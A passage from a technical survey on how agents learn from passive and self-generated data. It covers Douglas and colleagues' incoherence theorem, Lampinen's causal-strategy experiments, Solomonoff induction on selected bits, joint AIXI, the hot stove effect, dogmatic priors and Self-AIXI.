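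For example, suppose a safe action always returns 6, and a gamble returns 10 or −10 with equal probability. Every record with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a model asked for 10 always gambles and gets 0 on average. The model treats the request as evidence that the gamble will succeed, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a delusion. If the designer asks for 6, the model chooses the safe action, but the designer has to know that 6 is the best average return any policy can achieve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) limits the method to tasks with little randomness, or to targets that match the best policy's return. Setting a target far above any return in the data doesn't help, because training does not determine how the model responds to it.

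### Predictor-policy incoherence

Conditioning on success can also make an agent too cautious, as in the chess example of a sacrifice that few recorded players could follow up. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this predictor-policy incoherence with a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

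Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. They win a quarter of the time after a first diamond and half the time after a first heart, so only one in three winners started with a diamond. An agent that copies the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. Yet it would win every game it started with a diamond, because winners who start with a diamond always continue with diamonds. The agent wins two thirds of its games instead of all of them because its first choice reflects how the recorded players continued, even though it would continue differently.

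Retraining the model on the agent's own games fixes this. In those games, a first diamond always leads to a win and a first heart does so half the time, so each round of retraining on the winners doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and exceeds 99.9% after eight more rounds. The same procedure works for the investors, whose share is 10% after the first round, 71% after the second and 98% after the third.

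Douglas and colleagues prove a general version. For a policy π, let G(π) be the policy that results from conditioning on success:

G(π)(a | s) = P(a | s, success), when π chooses all the actions.

The incoherence of π is the sum, over all situations s, of the KL divergence between G(π) and π. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are the same. A policy has zero incoherence if conditioning it on success does not change it. According to the theorem, applying G repeatedly leads to an optimal policy in the limit, and the incoherence shrinks to zero.

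The theorem covers tasks that have a fixed number of steps and finitely many situations and actions, and that end in either success or failure. The agent must see the full situation, which excludes hidden knowledge like that in the box game. The first policy must give every action some probability in every situation, because conditioning can't make an action more common if it never occurs in the data. Each round requires new games with real outcomes, so the agent is no longer learning passively.

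Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. They then conditioned it on winning and had it play against random moves, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. The divergence between its conditioned and unconditioned play did not fall steadily, but this does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees zero incoherence only in the limit. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helps language models partly by removing delusions and incoherence, though they tested only small models on games.

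### What passive data must contain

Any of three changes to the records would let a passive learner understand the box game. If the recorded player opened boxes at random, half of them would contain frogs, and the learner would see that choosing a box does not put a prize in it. If the records included what the expert had been told, the learner would know why the expert chose each box. Or the recorded player could start without inside information, shake a box to hear whether it croaks, and then choose. The record would then contain everything the choice depended on, and the learner could also shake a box before choosing.

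Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents on data of this last kind. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with randomly drawn causal links between them. An expert set each variable in turn and observed how the others changed. Its goal was then to make one variable as large as possible, and it used the results of its experiments to choose what to set. The agents learned only to imitate these records.

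D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the test it had the strongest influence on E. An agent that had only memorised which variables affect which would have ignored D when asked to increase E. These agents ran the experiments, found the new connection and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. The best strategy matched their choices better than simpler rules did, such as repeating the action after which the goal variable had been largest. The agents had to be able to experiment during the test, because observation alone was not enough.

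A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agents learned to experiment only on those five, even for combinations that had never appeared in training. This result does not contradict the argument about the box game, because Lampinen and colleagues' expert bases its choices on experiments that are in the record, so it has no knowledge hidden from the imitator.

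Explanations can provide some of the information that actions leave out. In another task, every rewarded object in training stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues also trained the agents to predict written explanations of the rewards. When the distinctive features later appeared on different objects, the agents chose by shape or texture, depending on which their explanations had mentioned. An incorrect explanation would presumably have misled them.

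The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. The prompt contained four worked examples of experiments in which only two of the three features ever mattered. The model could handle a case in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Text on the internet contains many reports of experiments and repairs and their results, and Lampinen and colleagues argue that these reports give a model more than correlations, even though it only reads about the interventions. Their tasks had few variables and few possible experiments, however, and the agents trained from scratch had an unlimited supply of expert episodes. The researchers expect training on an agent's own actions to produce more robust strategies.

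### Universal imitation

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) gives conditions under which an ideal learner can turn its observations into correct actions. The learner uses a version of Solomonoff induction, a universal prediction method that favors short programs. In this version, each program generates both actions and observations. The learner updates the programs' weights only on what the world does, not on its own actions, which prevents the delusion in the box game. It acts by sampling from its predictions of what comes next.

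Suppose the data stream consists of questions, each followed by a space for an answer. A coin flip decides whether the world fills the space, so that the agent sees the answer, or the agent has to fill it. The agent cannot tell in advance which will happen. Let ρ be the probability that the agent must answer. Because the coin does not depend on the answer, the questions that the agent has to answer are a fair sample. The expected total error on them equals the expected total error on the questions that the world answers, multiplied by

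ρ/(1 − ρ).

This factor plays the same role as a density ratio.

A universal predictor's total expected error on what the world writes is at most −ln w, where w is the starting weight of the program that describes the world. If that program is 100 bits long and w is 2^−100, the limit is about 69. If each question has one definite answer and a fair coin decides whether the agent or the world answers it, the agent is expected to give at most about 69 wrong answers, however long the stream continues. If the agent answers 90% of the questions, the limit rises to about 624.

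An answer is right here if it matches what the world would have produced, whether or not it is a good answer. In the box game, such an agent would open each box half the time, as an observer without the expert's information would predict. Ortega states that the theorem guarantees neither high reward nor safety. The predictor is also an idealisation that assumes a way of sampling from the programs it combines.

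The guarantee can fail if the choice of which answers to show depends on the answers themselves, as with the clerk's deletions in the addition example. It can also fail if something reveals in advance that the agent will have to answer. A program could then give the world's answers when the world is due to answer and different ones when the agent is, and it would fit the observations as well as a program that always gives the world's answers. The agent's own earlier answers do not count as evidence, so they cannot distinguish between the two programs. The preference for shorter programs may still favour the right one, but the bound no longer applies.

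## Does an ideal predictor learn a simple rule when the rest of the data is arbitrary?

Ortega's limit on a universal imitator's mistakes depends on the length of a program that describes all the data the world produces. Often a short program can describe only part of that data. For example, a simple rule can distinguish colour films from black-and-white ones, but no short program produces the films themselves. When the rest of the data is arbitrary, the best-known ideal predictor can fail to become certain of even a trivial rule, although a small correction to its probabilities solves the problem.

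### Solomonoff induction and its guarantee

Ortega's universal imitator uses a version of Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. In the standard form, each hypothesis μᵢ gives a probability to every finite string of bits, and the mixture of all the hypotheses gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x),

where wᵢ is the starting weight of hypothesis i. A hypothesis with a program k bits long typically gets a weight of 2^−k. To predict whether the next bit after x will be b, the predictor divides ξ(xb) by ξ(x). Hypotheses that gave the history a high probability therefore have more influence on the forecast.

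The sum is at least as large as any single term, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x) for every string x. Taking logarithms gives a bound on log loss (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ wᵢ. For a hypothesis with a 100-bit program, the excess is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to sequences drawn from a computable distribution, meaning one for which a program can calculate the probability of each next bit to any desired accuracy. With probability 1, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, and the same mixture works for every computable distribution.

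The theorem requires a computable distribution for the whole sequence, and Sterkenburg considers it hard to judge whether the world always provides one. Even when it does, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful, as Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) point out with an example about films in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. The expected sum of squared errors is at most about 0.35k, plus a constant, where k is the length in bits of a program for the entire data source. If the rule for recognising colour takes 100 bits but the films take a billion, the limit is about 350 million. A useful guarantee would depend only on the rule, which would make the limit about 35.

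### A rule for every second bit

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes a simple test. In a binary sequence, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. A child would soon notice the repetition and predict the even bits perfectly. Experts tried for six years to determine whether Solomonoff induction does too, and *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) settled the question.

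If coin flips determine the odd bits, the convergence theorem applies, because "flip a coin, then repeat the result" defines a computable distribution. The theorem doesn't apply when no computable distribution describes the odd bits.

The mixture still includes the coin-and-copy hypothesis in that case, and the guarantee about log loss still holds, but it limits only the total loss. Suppose the hypothesis has a 50-bit program. Over 1,000 pairs, it loses 1 bit on each odd position and nothing on the even ones, so the mixture loses at most 1,050 bits. If the mixture loses 1,000 bits on the odd positions, it can lose at most 50 on the even ones. If it predicts the odd bits a little better than chance and loses only 900 on them, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 150 on the even bits. The loss allowed on the even bits can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

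A better hypothesis for the comparison would copy at even positions and use the mixture's own forecasts at odd positions. It would have the same loss as the mixture on the odd bits, so the mixture's extra loss on the even bits could never exceed a constant. But this hypothesis is not in the mixture, because its probabilities are too hard to compute. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, makes the argument work by giving the programs a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. For ordinary Solomonoff induction, Lattimore and colleagues needed a different proof.

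### Probability that the sequence will end

No program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will keep producing output or get stuck. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor therefore also includes the programs that get stuck.

M(x) is usually defined as the probability that a universal computer's output begins with the string x when the computer reads an endless series of coin flips as its program. Up to a constant factor, M is the same as a weighted mixture of all these programs. Nobody can calculate M exactly, but running more programs for longer gives estimates that rise towards it.

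Some programs print x and then nothing more. They contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities that M gives to a next bit of 0 and a next bit of 1 sum to less than 1. The missing probability is in effect the probability that the sequence will end. It shrinks to zero when the data come from a computable distribution. Most researchers accepted it for technical convenience.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the missing probability can remain large when the odd bits are arbitrary. They first construct a string that M treats as almost certain to end:

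1. Choose a number n, start with the empty string, and keep improving the estimates of M.
2. Whenever the estimate for one of the two possible continuations exceeds 2^−n, add the opposite bit to the string.
3. Continue in this way. Each added bit discards more than 2^−n of probability, so this can happen fewer than 2^n times. When the string stops growing, M gives each of its two continuations a probability of at most 2^−n.

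The finished string z is much more probable than its continuations. A short program that contains n can follow these steps and print z one bit at a time. After the last bit, it keeps checking for an estimate that crosses the threshold but never finds one, so it prints nothing more. Specifying n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so, ignoring constant factors, M(z) is at least about 1/n². The probability that z continues is therefore at most about 2n²/2^n, which is around 2 × 10^−26 for n = 100.

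Lattimore and colleagues then join many such strings, choosing each one so that it outweighs the effect of everything before it. The result is an infinite sequence on which M repeatedly gives a probability close to 1 that no further bit will come.

Finally, they write every bit of this sequence twice. For any program that prints the original sequence only up to a certain bit, there is another, longer by only a fixed number of bits, that prints the doubled sequence only up to the first copy of that bit. M also gives the doubled sequence at most a constant times the probability of the original. At infinitely many even positions, M therefore gives at least some fixed probability to the sequence ending, so its probability for the correct bit cannot converge to 1.

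The predictor fails to learn the copying rule even though the rule applies to half of all positions and never has an exception. This failure requires both arbitrary odd bits and missing probability. The convergence theorem rules it out when the odd bits come from a computable distribution, and the predictor also learns the rule if no probability is missing.

Even so, Lattimore and colleagues note that at even positions, M's probability for the correct bit stays above some positive constant, while its probability for the wrong bit shrinks to zero. Someone who always chooses the more probable bit will therefore make only finitely many mistakes there. M also has many versions, all equal up to constant factors, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the failure occurs for some but not all of them.

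### Why normalisation works

Normalisation removes the missing probability by dividing each forecast by the sum of the two:

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Suppose M gives 0.3 to the correct bit and 0.003 to the wrong one, which leaves 0.697 for the end of the sequence. Normalising raises the two bits' probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01. Solomonoff used and defended this correction. According to Lattimore and colleagues, predicting with the normalised version, M_norm, is no harder computationally than predicting with M.

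The positive theorem covers far more than copied bits. Let f be a rule that, given the history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. Suppose f is total and computable, meaning that some program computes its output for every possible history in finite time. If f makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, then M_norm's probability for the correct bit converges to 1 at the positions where f predicts. The rest of the sequence can be anything. For copied bits, f repeats the last bit at even positions and abstains at odd ones. In a stream of pictures and labels, f would predict the labels and abstain on the pictures.

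The proof compares the programs that print the history followed by the wrong bit with those that print it followed by the right bit. Because f always gives an answer, we can watch any program's output and detect the first bit that contradicts f. By stopping at that bit, we can convert the programs that print the wrong bit into programs that print exactly the history and the wrong bit, then halt.

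Let m(x) be the total weight of programs that print exactly x and halt. The conversion shows that M's probability for the history plus the wrong bit is at most a constant times m of that string. Making a halting program flip the last bit of its output adds at most a constant to its length, so M's probability for the history plus the wrong bit is also at most another constant times m of the history plus the right bit.

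The last step uses a theorem that m(x)/M(x) shrinks to zero along every infinite sequence. Roughly, a program that halts after exactly n bits must also encode where to halt, which other programs do not need to do. The wrong bit's share of the probability therefore also shrinks to zero. In 2011 the theorem's only known proof was unpublished and had been communicated privately by four mathematicians. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, and their 2026 paper gives its own proof.

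The theorem requires f to always give an answer, because if f could run forever on some histories, an observer might never learn whether a program had contradicted f. Lattimore and colleagues can relax this requirement so that f must answer only on histories that occur in the actual sequence. They suspect that the theorem fails for rules that abstain by running forever.

### Errors that shrink but never stop adding up

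Convergence to 1 can be slow. The normalised predictor's error at a position is the probability it gives to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the sum of these errors has an upper bound that depends on the complexity of the rule, as it does when a program generates the whole sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no such bound exists, because even for copied bits the errors add up to infinity on some sequences.

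The growth is very slow. At infinitely many points N in such a sequence, the total error up to N is at least a constant times log N / log log N. With natural logarithms, this expression is about 5 for a million bits and about 8 for a trillion.

Whether the sum of the errors is finite or infinite affects how one should act on the predictions. The sum is the expected number of mistakes by someone who draws each answer at random from the predictor's probabilities. On these sequences it is infinite, but someone who always gives the more probable answer makes only finitely many mistakes. The chess network that missed a checkmate when it sampled its moves shows the same difference in practice.

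Bauwens and Kuznetsov also prove that the sum is finite if each error is first squared, or raised to any other power above 1, so large errors cannot recur forever. Their upper bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program. For classification rules that run within a fixed time limit, they prove a bound that grows only polynomially.

The question of whether the sun will always rise illustrates the infinite sum. If each zero stands for a sunrise, then after a long enough run of zeros the predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to all later bits being zero together. Now suppose that only the even bits are always zero and the odd bits are arbitrary. The predictor's probability that the next even bit is zero approaches 1, but the product of these probabilities over all later even bits can still be zero, in which case the predictor assigns zero probability to the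 rule holding forever. This happens only for very unusual odd bits, since every computable distribution assigns probability zero to the set of all such sequences.

### When the arbitrary bits are actions

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply these results to agents. They start with AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI predicts with a universal mixture and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Each hypothesis in the mixture takes the agent's actions as inputs and predicts only the percepts, which are the observations and rewards the environment sends back.

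AIXI thus treats itself as outside the world, like a person playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world, and the same laws produce its percepts and its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study "joint AIXI", which uses M to predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. It then plans using M's forecasts for each percept after a given action. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that current AI agents built on foundation models also predict actions and percepts jointly.

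The sequence of copied bits can be treated as an environment in which the odd bits are the agent's actions and the even bits are its percepts. Each percept is a reward that copies the action before it, so action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives a reward of 0. The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues implies that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes certain that the reward will copy the action. The probability it assigns to the whole series of percepts, given the actions, shrinks to zero.

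AIXI's own mixture does not have this problem. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for a deterministic rule with a k-bit program, the errors of such a mixture sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the inputs and even without normalisation. If the echo rule has a 20-bit program, the limit is about 14 plus the constant.

### How actions change the weights

The two mixtures differ in what counts as evidence. In both, a hypothesis gains weight when it gives a high probability to the percepts. In the joint mixture, it also gains weight when it gives a high probability to the agent's actions:

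joint weight ∝ starting weight × probability of past percepts × probability of past actions,

AIXI's weight ∝ starting weight × probability of past percepts.

In both lines, the probability of each percept is conditional on the history and the latest action.

Suppose the agent has taken 11 actions and received 10 echoes, and the mixture contains only two hypotheses. Under "coin and echo", the agent acts at random and the environment returns each action. Under "silence", the agent takes exactly the 11 recorded actions, the environment returns the recorded percepts after the first 10, and then nothing more happens. "Silence" starts with 1/256 the weight of "coin and echo". Both hypotheses fit the percepts perfectly, but "silence" gives the actions a probability of 1, while "coin and echo" gives them 2^−11, or 1 in 2,048.

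| | Joint mixture | AIXI's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of "silence" against "coin and echo" | 8 to 1 | 1 to 256 |
| Probability of the correct percept | 11% | 99.6% |
| The same after normalisation | 100% | 100% |

If the actions were simple, the full joint mixture would soon recover. For example, if the agent always chose action 1, the hypothesis "always action 1, always echoed" would explain the actions just as well and would keep making predictions. The sequence of Lattimore and colleagues is difficult because its odd bits keep favouring programs that stop producing output.

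Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as following a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an action is both evidence about the world and a cause of what happens next. The learner in Ortega and colleagues' box game treated its own choice the same way. AIXI does not, because its mixture updates only on percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter also define a hybrid mixture, which contains all the joint hypotheses but scores them only on their predictions of percepts. They prove that, up to a constant factor, it gives every series of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does. It therefore learns the echo whatever the agent does.

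Normalisation also works for joint AIXI's predictor. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic computable environment, the normalised predictor's probability for the actual percept converges to 1 on any infinite sequence of actions. The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues applies because a program can calculate each percept from the history and the latest action, so the rule f can predict every percept and abstain on every action. Convergence is guaranteed only for percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so the predictor's forecasts for untried actions can remain wrong. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's result shows that the errors can still sum to infinity on an unfavourable sequence of actions.

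### Would an agent take the bad actions?

In the theorem about the echo environment, an adversary chooses the sequence of actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever produce such a sequence. They assume the worst because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its mixture, so the usual guarantees about the combined history have no basis. Meulemans and colleagues likewise conclude that the history may fall outside the agent's hypotheses. They add that Wyeth and Hutter presented joint AIXI to illustrate such failures, not as a good design.

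The convergence theorem gives a clearer answer for an agent that runs on an actual computer. If a program chooses the actions, possibly using random numbers, and the environment is also computable, the whole history comes from a computable distribution, so the predictor converges with probability 1, even without normalisation. But the theorem's limit on the total error depends on the length of a program for the agent and the environment together. If the agent is a large neural network, that program could be billions of bits long, and the limit would be as unhelpful as the one for films. The limit for AIXI's mixture depends only on the environment.

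An environment can also be partly random, for example by echoing the action 90% of the time and returning the opposite bit otherwise. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the normalised predictor's forecasts would converge to 90% when the actions are arbitrary, and Wyeth and Hutter thought a positive answer unlikely. Kusum has since proved convergence for the predictor with a reflective oracle. The result also holds when the rule gives only a range for the probability of the next bit. The expected sum of squared errors has an upper limit that depends on the length of the rule's description, not on the rest of the data. Kusum states that the question remains open for ordinary Solomonoff induction.

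## What does an agent fail to learn about the actions it never takes?

An agent gets no data about the results of actions it doesn't take, so its forecasts for them can stay wrong however well it predicts everything it sees. Suppose a commuter's usual route always takes 30 minutes. A new route takes 20 minutes on 70% of days and 40 minutes on the other 30%, so it averages 26 minutes and is the better choice. The commuter tries it once and, if that trip is slow, never takes it again.

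Thirty per cent of such commuters will always believe that the new route takes 40 minutes. They make all their later trips on the usual route, where their predictions are always right, so no later data correct this belief. The other 70% at first expect the new route to take only 20 minutes, but they keep using it and their estimate moves towards 26. The average belief across all commuters is then 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 26 = 30.2 minutes, which makes the new route look slightly worse than the usual one. If commuters also give up later, whenever their average time on the new route rises above 30 minutes, 43% eventually abandon the better route for good.

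### The hot stove effect

A learner that repeats whatever went well will correct its overestimates but keep its underestimates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold stoves too. They show that the effect biases the learner against risky and novel options, so it can look risk-averse without disliking risk. Learning more slowly or remembering less reliably weakens the effect, but also makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

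The effect also occurs when an agent samples an option less often without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero, but only one more if they averaged below. The learner's estimate, the average of all its samples, has a mean of −0.14 and is below zero for 59% of learners. Ten more samples shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one more sample shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. The bias disappears for a learner that keeps sampling, but persists for the disappointed commuter, who stops.

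Bayesian learners, who give each sample its proper weight, are not too pessimistic on average. Their current estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so no sampling plan can systematically lower it. But Denrell proves that when payoffs and initial beliefs are both normally distributed, most Bayesian learners who sample more after good results end up with estimates below the true average for all such options. A minority overestimates by a larger amount, which offsets these underestimates.

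### One-sided feedback

A lender must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. Its records show when it lent to someone who defaulted, but not when it refused someone who would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same one-sided feedback in school admissions, hiring, healthcare and criminal justice. In one of its examples, a range of models would accept only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. The records then contain only good outcomes and no information about the cases those models reject.

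An agent's action can also hide part of an observation. Suppose daily demand for a product is spread evenly between 0 and 100 units, and a shop stocks 50. On days when it sells out, it knows only that demand was at least 50. If it ignores those days, average demand on the remaining days is 25. Suppose it then stocks 37.5 units, halfway between 25 and the mean of 50 from an older, complete record. It sells out more often, which lowers its next estimate, and if it keeps using this rule, its stock settles at about 33 units. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) proves that estimates of this kind drift downwards even when they start at the true mean.

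### What AIXI learns about its own policy

The commuter and the shop follow crude rules, but ideal planning does not fully solve the problem. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, plans with a universal mixture over environments. Let V_ν^π(h) be the value of policy π in environment ν after history h. This is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI's estimate of the value is

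V_ξ^π(h) = Σ w(ν | h) V_ν^π(h),

where w(ν | h) is the weight of environment ν after history h. AIXI follows the policy with the highest estimate. Its calculation includes the benefit of learning, so it will try an unfamiliar action when the information is worth the expected cost. After one slow trip, it might well try the new route again.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a guarantee called on-policy value convergence. If the true environment μ is in the mixture, then for any policy π,

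V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 along the histories that π produces in μ. As in Solomonoff's convergence theorem, the mixture's forecasts of what will happen under π converge to the true probabilities, here however far ahead they look. Because rewards are limited, two sets of forecasts that nearly agree can't imply very different values.

AIXI therefore learns the value of its own policy, but the theorem does not show that it learns the value of any other. If AIXI underestimates a better policy, it may never follow that policy and so never see the evidence that would change its estimate.

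Leike illustrates this with a theorem by Laurent Orseau. In one environment, staying put earns a reward of 1/2 at every step, while exploring leads to a long stretch of zero rewards before the agent returns. The later the agent explores, the longer this stretch lasts, so the true value of exploring shrinks towards zero.

If AIXI kept exploring forever, then by on-policy convergence the value it expects when it sets out to explore would also shrink towards zero. But the true hypothesis about this environment always predicts correctly, so its weight never drops below its starting value w. Under that hypothesis staying is worth 1/2, so AIXI always values staying at w/2 or more. Eventually AIXI would expect less than w/2 from exploring, so it stops exploring permanently.

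A second environment could be identical until AIXI stops exploring, but give a reward of 1 at every step if AIXI explores from then on. AIXI receives the same percepts in both environments, so it still doesn't explore and earns 1/2 forever. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". It occurs for any starting weights that give every computable environment some weight.

### A prior that forbids exploration

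Some starting weights, which together form the agent's prior, have a much worse effect. In 2015 Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy the designer chooses. Leike's thesis gives the construction:

1. Choose a computable policy π, such as "do nothing".
2. For every environment ν, add a copy that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π. After any deviation, the copy gives zero reward forever.
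3. Give the copies a total weight of 1 − ε and the ordinary environments a total weight of ε, where ε is small.

While the agent follows π, each environment and its copy make identical predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. With ε = 0.01, the copies keep 99% of the weight. If AIXI deviates, it expects at most

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01.

AIXI therefore follows π for as long as it expects π to be worth more than 0.01, even if another action would earn the maximum reward. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI will also get only a third right, while someone guessing at random would get half.

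The dogmatic prior does almost no harm to prediction, but it can make an agent lose nearly all its reward. The new mixture contains the original one with a weight of 1%, so its total log loss on any history is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, higher than the original's.

Leike makes the same contrast between prediction and action using programming languages. A universal mixture measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the language. The choice of language matters little for prediction, because changing it adds only a limited number of errors. No similar limit protects AIXI, because a strange language can make the threatening environments very short to describe.

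Leike acknowledges that such a language seems unnatural, but finds no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A designer could require that the language be easy to translate into some standard language, but would then have to justify the standard. Leike concludes that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a prior, with no remaining proof that it is optimal in any objective and useful sense.

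### Exploration when losses are permanent

An agent can learn about actions it would otherwise never take by exploring more than seems best given its beliefs. But some environments contain traps, where one action causes a loss that nothing can reverse. Leike gives an example with two possible environments. In one, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever. In the other, the doors are swapped. Whichever door the agent chooses, it gets 0 forever in one of the two environments, and it learns which environment it is in too late to switch.

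Traps greatly reduce how much exploration is reasonable. Suppose a safe action earns 0.5 per step, and an untried action earns either 1 or 0 per step. If the agent can switch back after one bad step and has about 1,000 steps left, trying the action once is worthwhile when the chance of the good result exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If a bad result leaves the agent stuck at 0 permanently, the chance has to exceed 1 in 2. An agent that estimates the chance at 40% will reasonably decline, and will never learn what the action would have earned.

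Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes an agent explore more. In Leike's version, the agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights. It follows the best policy for that environment for long enough that later rewards hardly count, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in 100 is an ordinary environment. If the best policy for that environment departs from π and the agent then receives any reward above zero, that reward rules out every threatening copy at once.

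Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero. The true environment must be in the mixture, but it can be random and depend on the whole history. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

The method corrects overestimates and underestimates in different ways. When the agent acts on a sampled environment that predicts too much reward, it receives less than predicted and gives that environment less weight. When it acts on one that predicts too little, it may learn nothing, like the commuter who stays on the usual route. But the agent also keeps sampling environments close to the true one. Acting on those brings more reward than the pessimistic environments predicted, so the agent gives the pessimistic ones less weight too.

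"The best value available from its current position" is a weak standard when there are traps. Once an agent is in one, every action is equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal. Worse, to become optimal in every environment, an agent has to test apparent traps, because one of them might hide a large reward. Leike summarizes the dilemma in a sentence suggested by Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

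A stronger guarantee holds where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has acted badly for a long time can switch to the best policy and do almost as well as if it had followed that policy from the start, with the difference shrinking to zero as time passes. In such environments, the regret of Thompson sampling per step also shrinks to zero, provided the agent gives every future reward some weight, never gives a later reward more weight than an earlier one, and looks ahead over a period that grows more slowly than the time elapsed. With the usual fixed rate of discounting, that period stays constant. Recoverability is then a very strong requirement, because the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery.

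Even without traps, Thompson sampling can explore too much. Leike describes a slot machine in which a known arm always pays slightly less than 1, one of the unknown arms pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If there are 100 unknown arms and the known arm pays 0.99, an agent that always pulls the known arm loses a total of 1 over 100 pulls compared with the best arm. Thompson sampling tries the unknown arms one after another and loses about 50.

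An agent can also learn from exploration by others. Leike discusses a theorem of Hutter's in which another policy produces the history. If there is a series of policies whose value on that history approaches the best possible in every environment in the mixture, then AIXI's value approaches the best possible in the true environment. A record of someone else's risky experiments can therefore teach AIXI things it would not have tried to learn itself, provided the record covers enough.

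### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that predicts its own actions also needs to predict what it would do in situations it has never entered. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced such an agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Unlike AIXI, it learns to predict its own actions, using a mixture over policies, written ζ, alongside its mixture over environments. At each step, Self-AIXI chooses the action that would have the highest value if it behaved as ζ predicts from then on.

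Self-AIXI therefore optimises only its next action, whereas AIXI plans all its future actions. But each improved action becomes data for ζ, which improves ζ's forecasts of the agent's behaviour, and later choices build on those forecasts. Douglas and colleagues' game-playing agents improved in a similar way when they retrained on their own games. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

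Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. They do not aim for the strongest forms of asymptotic optimality, partly because agents that achieve them "die with certainty". Their proof assumes that the mixture over policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. It also makes an assumption about histories that the agent does not produce, which they call being "sensible off-policy".

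The condition concerns the shortfall, which is the value of the best possible behaviour minus the value of the behaviour that ζ predicts, both according to the agent's mixture over environments. On average, the largest shortfall after any available action must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent takes. Here 1 + α is less than 1/γ, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, the largest shortfall can be only about 1% greater. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic cases, but they do not prove it.

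*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", and gives an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, and ζ gives a 40% chance that the agent would swim. Jumping in then looks worth 0.4, so the agent stays. If it were in the water, it would see that swimming is better and would certainly swim. But it never jumps, so ζ never gets the data that would correct the forecast.

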